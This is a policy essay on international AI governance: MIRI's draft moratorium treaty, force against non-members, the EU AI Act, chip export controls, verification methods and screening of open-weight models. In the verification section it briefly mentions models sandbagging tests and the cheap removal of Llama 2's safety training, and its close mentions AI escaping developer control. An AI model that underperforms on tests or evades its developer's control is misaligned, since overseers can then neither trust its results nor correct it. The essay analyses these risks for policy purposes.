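Once the United States and China had joined, most other states would probably be past the tipping point in Barrett's model. They trade heavily with one or both, and would give up only large training runs, which they could not afford anyway. It is plausible that nearly all would follow, as Scher and colleagues expect.

That does little to explain why the first two would join. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to stop. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has pointed to the Alibaba chief executive's announcement of a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The paper uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can still serve a state's own interest under certain conditions.

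For example, suppose two equal states can each race or stop. Winning the race is worth 100, and each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is the same whether one or both race.

| Outcome for a state | 6% chance of catastrophe | 15% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the other stops | 40 | −50 |
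| Both race | −10 | −100 |
| It stops and the other races | −60 | −150 |

At a 6% risk of catastrophe, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both stopped. At 15%, a state prefers to stop if it is confident that the other will, and otherwise prefers to race. The change comes at 10%, where the expected loss from a catastrophe equals the prize. Above that level, an agreement with good inspection could hold without penalties, because neither side would want to break it.

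A government that puts the danger at 6% would also have to face a penalty. Racing alone would gain it 40, so the expected penalty would have to exceed 40. The prize could also be worth far more than 100 to a government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent military superiority. Whether the superpowers join therefore depends mostly on how dangerous their leaders think superintelligence is, which rules for outsiders cannot determine.

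MIRI proposes starting gradually, with a joint declaration by the two leaders, private exchanges about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes another report that calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as part of a deal among all major powers to spread development over perhaps a decade. A slowdown would restrict both countries less than a halt, but each would still need to monitor the other.

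Like the Montreal Protocol, the middle-power agreement would take effect only once its members met a threshold. The Protocol's threshold was based on consumption of the chemicals it controlled, but the AI agreement's would be based on GDP and population, so the agreement could take effect with most of the world's advanced AI companies and data centres still outside it.

### Whether members would bear the cost

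Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States would give up its lead over China, and its AI companies could not train better general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of the lead, along with costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of useful AI and the risk of exposing secrets to inspectors. They consider these drawbacks acceptable if the chance of extinction is even 10%, but a legislator who thinks it is one in a million would not.

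Once the two had joined, they would find it comparatively easy to justify refusing to sell AI chips to outsiders. They would lose some sales, but an outsider's purchase could make their sacrifices pointless. The Montreal Protocol's members refused to trade in CFCs with non-members for the same reason. Members of an AI agreement would, however, have strong commercial reasons to approve sales of phone and laptop chips, which add much less to the danger.

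Middle powers would face greater losses from the beginning. If they banned AI services from every non-member, their companies and public offices would immediately lose the leading American and Chinese products, before the ban had any effect on American or Chinese policy. Both superpowers could also retaliate, and many middle powers depend on the United States for defence. Acting together would spread the damage, but even a large bloc can back down, as the European Union did over its airline charge in 2012.

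### Force against a state that never signed

Under the draft agreement, members would agree that stopping superintelligence can count as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, even before any attack. They would also promise not to retaliate for another member's limited strike or treat it as a provocation. These commitments would bind only members, so a non-member would keep the protection from attack that it has under the Charter and customary international law.

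Under its Article 103, the Charter would also prevail over the draft. Most international lawyers regard the ban on aggression as a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement, and the Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with such a rule. The draft could therefore make a strike politically easier for members without making it lawful. The middle-power proposal has the same problem, because its members cannot redefine "armed attack" for non-members by agreeing among themselves.

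If the United States and China led the coalition, neither would veto a Security Council resolution authorising force, though Russia, France or Britain might. The draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps to try before a strike, but does not require the Council's approval. Middle powers could not obtain such a resolution against the United States or China, since either could veto it.

Scher and colleagues reply that states already attack programmes they fear, and that clear conditions for strikes would make misuse less likely. A member would need credible evidence to strike, and would have to use proportionate means, publish its reasons and stop when the danger ended. It could not use the threat as a pretext to seize territory or overthrow a government. The Executive Council would review each strike, but it decides by consensus and its only two members are the United States and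 China, so each could apparently block a finding against its own strike.

The debate began before the draft was written. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre in a country outside an AI agreement, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers would sabotage any rival that came close to controlling superintelligence, and that this threat could deter all of them from trying. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that, even without a treaty, America's rivals may be tempted into preventive conflict over American AI. That warning supports Scher and colleagues' case for agreeing on conditions in advance.

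### A nuclear-armed outsider

Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons and could stay out of the agreement. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. An Indian company could therefore trigger the clause on the use of force with a training run of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, smaller than the one used for DeepSeek-V3. The Indian government would probably not believe that the United States would bomb India over such a model, so the threat would not deter it.

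The threat of attack would become more believable as a project came closer to superintelligence, but carrying it out would also become more dangerous. The attacker would have to judge the project's progress from uncertain intelligence, while the target would have strong reasons to finish quickly and copy the model to other sites. Many data centres are near cities. A government that saw missiles coming could not be sure they were aimed only at data centres, and might fire its own.

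MIRI's supporters can answer that the coalition would seldom reach that point. North Korea has nuclear weapons but no way to make advanced AI chips, so export controls might be enough. Sabotage would also be less risky than an air strike. And Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence outside the treaty as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so in their view doing nothing also risks everyone's lives.

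Whether a strike is justified depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of producing superintelligence, which would then have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 5%, and a strike that halved the project's chance of success would reduce it by 2.5 percentage points. If the strike had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war and the two disasters were equally bad, it would do more harm than good. If instead the project had an 80% chance of success and superintelligence was certain to cause a catastrophe, the same strike would reduce the risk by 40 points. Critics and drafters of the clause could therefore accept the same reasoning but reach opposite conclusions because they estimate the probabilities differently.

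The case for sanctions and sabotage is stronger, because a failed attempt does much less harm. But a state that has nuclear weapons and its own chips, and firmly believes in the value of superintelligence, could probably withstand both. Threatening to bomb such a state would add little, because it would be unlikely to believe the threat.

### The charge that poorer states would be locked out

Belfield expects critics to make the same charge against a chip agreement that they have made against the NPT, that it arrogantly divides the world into states that may have a technology and states that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent it. He replies that his agreement would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, and that a country could regain access by complying.

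Compliance would be hardest for governments with few resources. Many still lack working controls on nuclear-related exports, and could hardly certify and inspect an AI industry. They might lose access to advanced chips because they lacked staff, even if they did not intend to build anything dangerous.

MIRI's draft answers part of the charge well, because its limits would apply to the leading powers too, unlike the NPT's ban on nuclear weapons. MIRI also wants richer members to pay part of the monitoring costs, provide technical help and let poorer members use their computing clusters for useful work such as medical research.

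The limits would still affect companies unequally. Companies that trained large models before the treaty could keep using them, while a Nigerian company could not train one of the same size. Two governments would also decide nearly everything, and they could amend the treaty for all members without the consent that amendments normally need. A state that objected could leave only after giving up its large chip clusters.

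*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version published on the If Anyone Builds It book website, shares power more widely. Every member would have a vote at a yearly conference. The council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states from different regions. A majority of the council could order an inspection. Poorer states would have more reason to join, but the United States and China would have less, because the other members could outvote them on inspections of their own data centres.

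## Could AI screening be enforced in every state?

Requiring AI screening would burden a government less than halting training, because developers could keep building and selling models. But other governments can observe and influence some of the companies that would owe the three duties much more than others.

| Duty | Who would carry it out | What other states can see | Ways around it | Levers on an outsider |
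|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The few companies that train the most capable models | That a new model is on sale, and any results the developer publishes | Developing or publishing from a state with no such duty | Access to large markets; chip licences |
| Customer checks | Companies that rent out large numbers of chips | Buildings, power lines and chip shipments, but not who logs in | Owning the chips; renting a few in many places; Chinese or smuggled chips | Chip licences; trade blacklists |
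| Checks on use | Companies that run AI services | How the service answers trial requests, but not what its customers ask | Running an open-weight model; using a service in another state | Market access; blocking the service |

Checks on use are the easiest to test from abroad. A British official can open an account with a Chinese chatbot and send it fifty dangerous requests, much as American officials will place trial orders with foreign DNA suppliers. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models do about as well as Western ones on tests of dual-use biological knowledge but have much weaker safeguards against misuse. Better safeguards would still do little to stop a determined user, who can run an open-weight model instead.

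Customer checks are much harder to observe, since nobody outside a Thai data centre can see who is using it. But the United States has more leverage over the operator, which needs new chips every few years and must get American approval for most of them. Other governments know when a model goes on sale and can demand its test results, but they may never hear of a model that a company uses only internally.

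### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. It places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' parameters from theft.

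These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must let the developer respond before imposing a fine, so four months is too short to judge its enforcement.

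An American developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, $8 billion of it from Europe, would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion and would lose $8 billion a year in revenue if it left Europe, so it will probably pay for the tests. A Chinese developer that gives its model away and has no European office or customers has much less to lose, and the Commission would find little to seize.

The threshold can also miss capable models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a third of the operations at which the law presumes systemic risk, although the Commission can designate smaller models on other grounds. The Act exempts military and national security uses. Developers can also avoid it by keeping their models out of Europe, and *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) says that numerous AI companies have refused to release models to European consumers. Withholding a model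 from Europe does little to protect Europeans, since a pandemic planned with the model's help on another continent would still reach them.

### American, Chinese and voluntary rules

President Trump has argued that the United States needs no new rules specific to AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The main federal measure that resembles screening is the November 2026 export rule, which requires chip exporters to find out whom foreign data centres serve. The check is for customers headquartered in China and other restricted countries, so a group in India or Britain that wanted to train a model for making weapons would pass it.

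California has gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, its frontier AI law has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the state cannot stop a release because of a bad test result. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

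China comes closest to requiring approval before launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment mostly covers content that the government forbids. The rules apply only to services open to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a Chinese company offers only abroad.

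Leading developers from several countries, including China, made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to release a model that exceeded them. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that leading companies have underfunded safety work they had promised and rushed products to market. The paper attributes this partly to competition, which would also pressure a company that wanted to keep its word.

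### AI diplomacy in 2026

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). France called for an international framework. The United States opposed a global regulator. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

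Trump was more willing to talk to China. That week he and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Exchanging methods would help prepare for a testing duty, but it would not require any company to run a test.

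The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on safety measures, but this needs confirmation. Analysts quoted in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits. Bessent said the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The three screening duties don't cover such decisions. The presidents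 expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The Security Council has discussed AI since 2023, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked it to support common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods of verifying risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Press accounts of the September and November meetings mention no draft resolution that would require every state to pass AI laws, the way Resolution 1540 required laws on weapons materials. The United States could veto such a resolution, and its present position suggests that it would.

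That position could change after a disaster. The Bush administration distrusted international institutions, but it sponsored Resolution 1540 after the attacks of September 2001. Baker and colleagues expect that an attack or near miss involving AI could lead rivals to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did.

### What other states could verify

A government can learn some things about another country's AI without permission. Satellites show large data centres under construction, and intelligence agencies can follow purchases of chips and power equipment. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that outsiders cannot reliably learn what the chips are computing. The paper assesses whether states could check compliance with several kinds of agreement, today or after five years of serious work.

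| Agreement | Checkable today | Checkable after five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

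The screening duties mostly belong with the rules on data centres. Harack and colleagues are hopeful about enforcing those rules, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread a large training run over many small sites.

Their method would let a country prove that a model had passed a test without handing the model over. Hardware in the developer's data centre would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model's parameters and code. The string reveals nothing about the model, but changing a single parameter would produce a different string. The developer would then send the encrypted model to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded together. A computer there would recalculate the string to confirm that it had the right model, run the other country's secret test on it and release only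 the result.

Some AI chips already have security features that could produce these strings. New devices in the network equipment could also produce them by recording the traffic between chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install these devices within months, though they say the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are unknown. New features inside the chips would take years to spread.

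Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They describe six sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. The last three could start with little preparation but depend on whether the people involved talk. Until researchers solve many remaining problems, a determined state could probably get around the technical measures.

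Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most other methods need years of research. They would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because so few companies make the chips. The three reports share some authors, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reports would be.

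Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can account for how the chips were used. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can prove what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, 200,000 remain unexplained. In that time, the chips could perform about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at half their peak speed and low precision, which is below the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A second month with as many unexplained hours would bring the total above the ceiling, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours over time and across sites.

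Nearly all of this requires the host state's consent. Baker and colleagues note that under an agreement, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in the nuclear regime. A state outside the agreement never promised to cooperate, so its refusal is not evidence of a violation. Other governments would have to offer it something in exchange for its consent, most likely chips.

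The technical methods are also designed for large projects. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which covers training a leading model but not running one on a few machines. Inspectors can confirm that a test took place without knowing whether it was any good. Scher and Thiergart call the science of testing models immature. A model may also perform worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

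### Open-weight models and the time that screening buys

Developers cannot recall a model's parameters after publishing them, and removing its safeguards can be cheap. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Testing before publication is therefore the last chance to screen an open-weight model, and it helps only if it is required of every developer able to publish a comparable model.

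If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model without testing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. With three developers, it is 27%. A state that brings most of the developers under its rule reduces the risk, but a single developer outside its rule can still supply a dangerous model to the whole world.

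Open-weight models also have benefits that a government would give up by banning them. They cost less to use, and researchers can examine them. They can also help defenders, who are sometimes hindered by the same safeguards that stop attackers. According to The Indian Express, Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

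Screening AI services delays misuse by roughly the time open-weight models need to catch up with closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. The lag changes with each major release, so that figure is only a rough guide to the end of 2026. The figure is also for general ability, and the lag could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous capability. ChinaTalk's comparison suggests that the lag is already small for biological knowledge, since many leading Chinese models are open-weight.

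A three-month lag leaves little time to prepare. The American policy on DNA screening, the last physical check on many biological designs, takes about eleven months from publication to full effect. A three-month lag would cover about a quarter of that, and a one-year lag would cover all of it. Checks on use could lengthen the lag a little. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger models, and a company can look for customers who collect answers in bulk.

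### A small state that hosts imported chips

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips partly because their data centres could rent computing power to Chinese companies, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. These countries have no American or Chinese inspectors and never agreed to an AI treaty. But they need foreign chips, which gives the United States a way to enforce customer checks there.

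The American rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export system. According to National Law Review, before American officials approve a licence for these four countries or Brazil, they will also consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and works with American investigators. The Malaysian government therefore has a reason to police data centres even if their operators are reluctant to answer questions.

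The inequality from the start of the report gives a rough answer for an operator. If secretly serving Chinese customers earns a data centre $10 million and losing its supply of American chips would cost it $60 million, the combined chance of detection and response has to exceed one in six to deter it. With a 40% chance of detection and a 50% chance that the United States then acts, the combined chance is 20% and the operator complies. If the chance of action falls to 30% because officials want to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, the combined chance drops to 12% and cheating becomes worth the risk. This is a realistic worry because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement within the government.

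To enforce testing, the United States could also block chip sales to any data centre that lets a customer train a very large model without testing it, and make inspections a condition of sale. A small state would probably accept these terms if Huawei could not supply enough chips on easier ones. Customer checks and testing therefore look enforceable in such a state, if the US government wants them.

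### A major power that refuses

In late 2026 the United States is the major power that most openly rejects an international rule. Other states have few ways to force it to accept one. It has a veto in the Security Council, and many of the governments that might object depend on it for chips and defence. The Netherlands could refuse to sell it chipmaking machines, but the United States could retaliate.

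Other governments have more influence over American companies. If the EU enforces its AI Act, American developers have to test the models they sell there, even if the US president opposes global regulation. They would probably run one set of tests for all markets, since the results do not depend on where the customer lives. But a developer could release a model in the US first and delay only the European version. The Act would not apply to a model that the company kept for its own research or that the American armed forces used.

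Threats may work less well against China, because its companies can sell to an enormous home market and the United States already denies them its best chips. Offering to sell them some of those chips in return for verified tests might achieve more than another threat.

ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. Contingent cooperation works only if both sides act together, as when two countries each give up missiles. In demonstrated cooperation, each side takes steps it wants to take anyway and lets the other see them. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon seems to fit demonstrated cooperation, because the test protects the government's own population and delays a developer by perhaps a few weeks. Holding back a model that fails is closer to contingent cooperation, because a rival could then overtake the company. The United States and China might therefore both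 adopt tests without a treaty, then disagree about what should happen when a model fails.

### A user running a downloaded model

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each fit in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A user can rent such a server for a few tens of dollars an hour, and many smaller models run on a good laptop. The American rule on remote access applies above roughly 760 chips of this class, so the server has about 1% of the chips needed to reach the threshold. Governments chose that threshold with training in mind, and lowering it to eight chips would cover many universities and small businesses.

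Nobody is in a position to screen this user. The developer may have tested the model before publishing it, but has no further contact with it. The company that rents out the server may know the customer's name but normally does not see what the user asks the model, and a user who owns the machine has no provider. Even a treaty signed by every state would not change this, so the main obstacle in this case is that nobody can see how the model is used, rather than state sovereignty.

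Police can still act on other evidence, such as suspicious purchases or a tip from an acquaintance. If a planned attack needs a physical ingredient, the supplier can check the order. A cyberattack needs no such ingredient, so defenders have to protect the systems it would target.

### The case for enforceability

Supporters of a screening rule can argue that it would require little of most states. Only a few have companies that can train a leading model, and those companies all depend on a supply chain with several chokepoints. If the United States and China required tests and the EU kept its own, nearly every leading model would face at least one test before release. Most other governments would only have to supervise data centres, in exchange for chips they already want.

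The rule would also burden developers less than a ban on training. A three-week test does not erase a developer's lead, and Harack and colleagues describe a way to confirm the result without exposing company secrets. Baker and colleagues add that verification could replace some blanket export bans. If the United States could check how buyers used their chips, Nvidia could sell to more customers without helping a foreign army, which would give the industry a reason to support inspections.

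Supporters can argue that screening is useful even if it doesn't stop every user. New abilities have usually appeared first in the models of a few well-funded companies. Testing those models gives governments early warning of abilities that will later be widely available, and time to repair software, stock vaccines and tighten controls on materials.

### The sceptics' case

McBride and Thierer think such agreements would fail because safe AI is hard to define and compliance is hard to check. Nuclear treaties had a clear aim and dealt with scarce, bulky materials, whereas people within a single country disagree about what makes an AI model safe. To check compliance, a foreign government would need deep access to models, data and code, which states would refuse because AI is central to their economies and armies. Even the first national safety institutes had trouble getting early access from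 companies. They expect countries that feel threatened to cheat, so an agreement would bind the United States and leave its rivals free to catch up.

They also worry about free speech, since restricting a model's answers limits what people can learn from it. Checks on use raise a related problem, because a company that reads every request for signs of a weapon can also look for signs of dissent, and some governments would order it to. Baker and colleagues favour verification but share the fear that it could concentrate power. They suggest limiting it to very large projects, which would leave most everyday use unscreened.

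Some of this argument looks weaker than it did in January 2025. McBride and Thierer expected authoritarian governments to refuse limits, but in 2026 China asked for coordination while the United States rejected global rules. Such a request commits China to little, though, and Xi has not offered to let inspectors into Chinese data centres. The objection about access would be much weaker if a neutral data centre worked as its designers hope, but nobody has built one. The difficulty of defining safety matters less for a narrow rule, such as a test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

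The sceptics' best point is that training is getting cheaper. At the rate of progress cited in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train today would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in three years. Many more companies and states could then afford to train one, so a rule that now covers a handful of developers would have to cover hundreds.

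Supporters can reply that the leading companies will have moved on by then and that the rule should follow the newest abilities, but they would then be accepting that older abilities, including dangerous ones, eventually escape control. In that case, screening would be most useful against dangers for which a second defence can be ready in time, such as engineered viruses, where DNA screening could be that defence. It would be much less useful against an AI system that escapes its developer's control, because nobody yet knows what the second defence would be.
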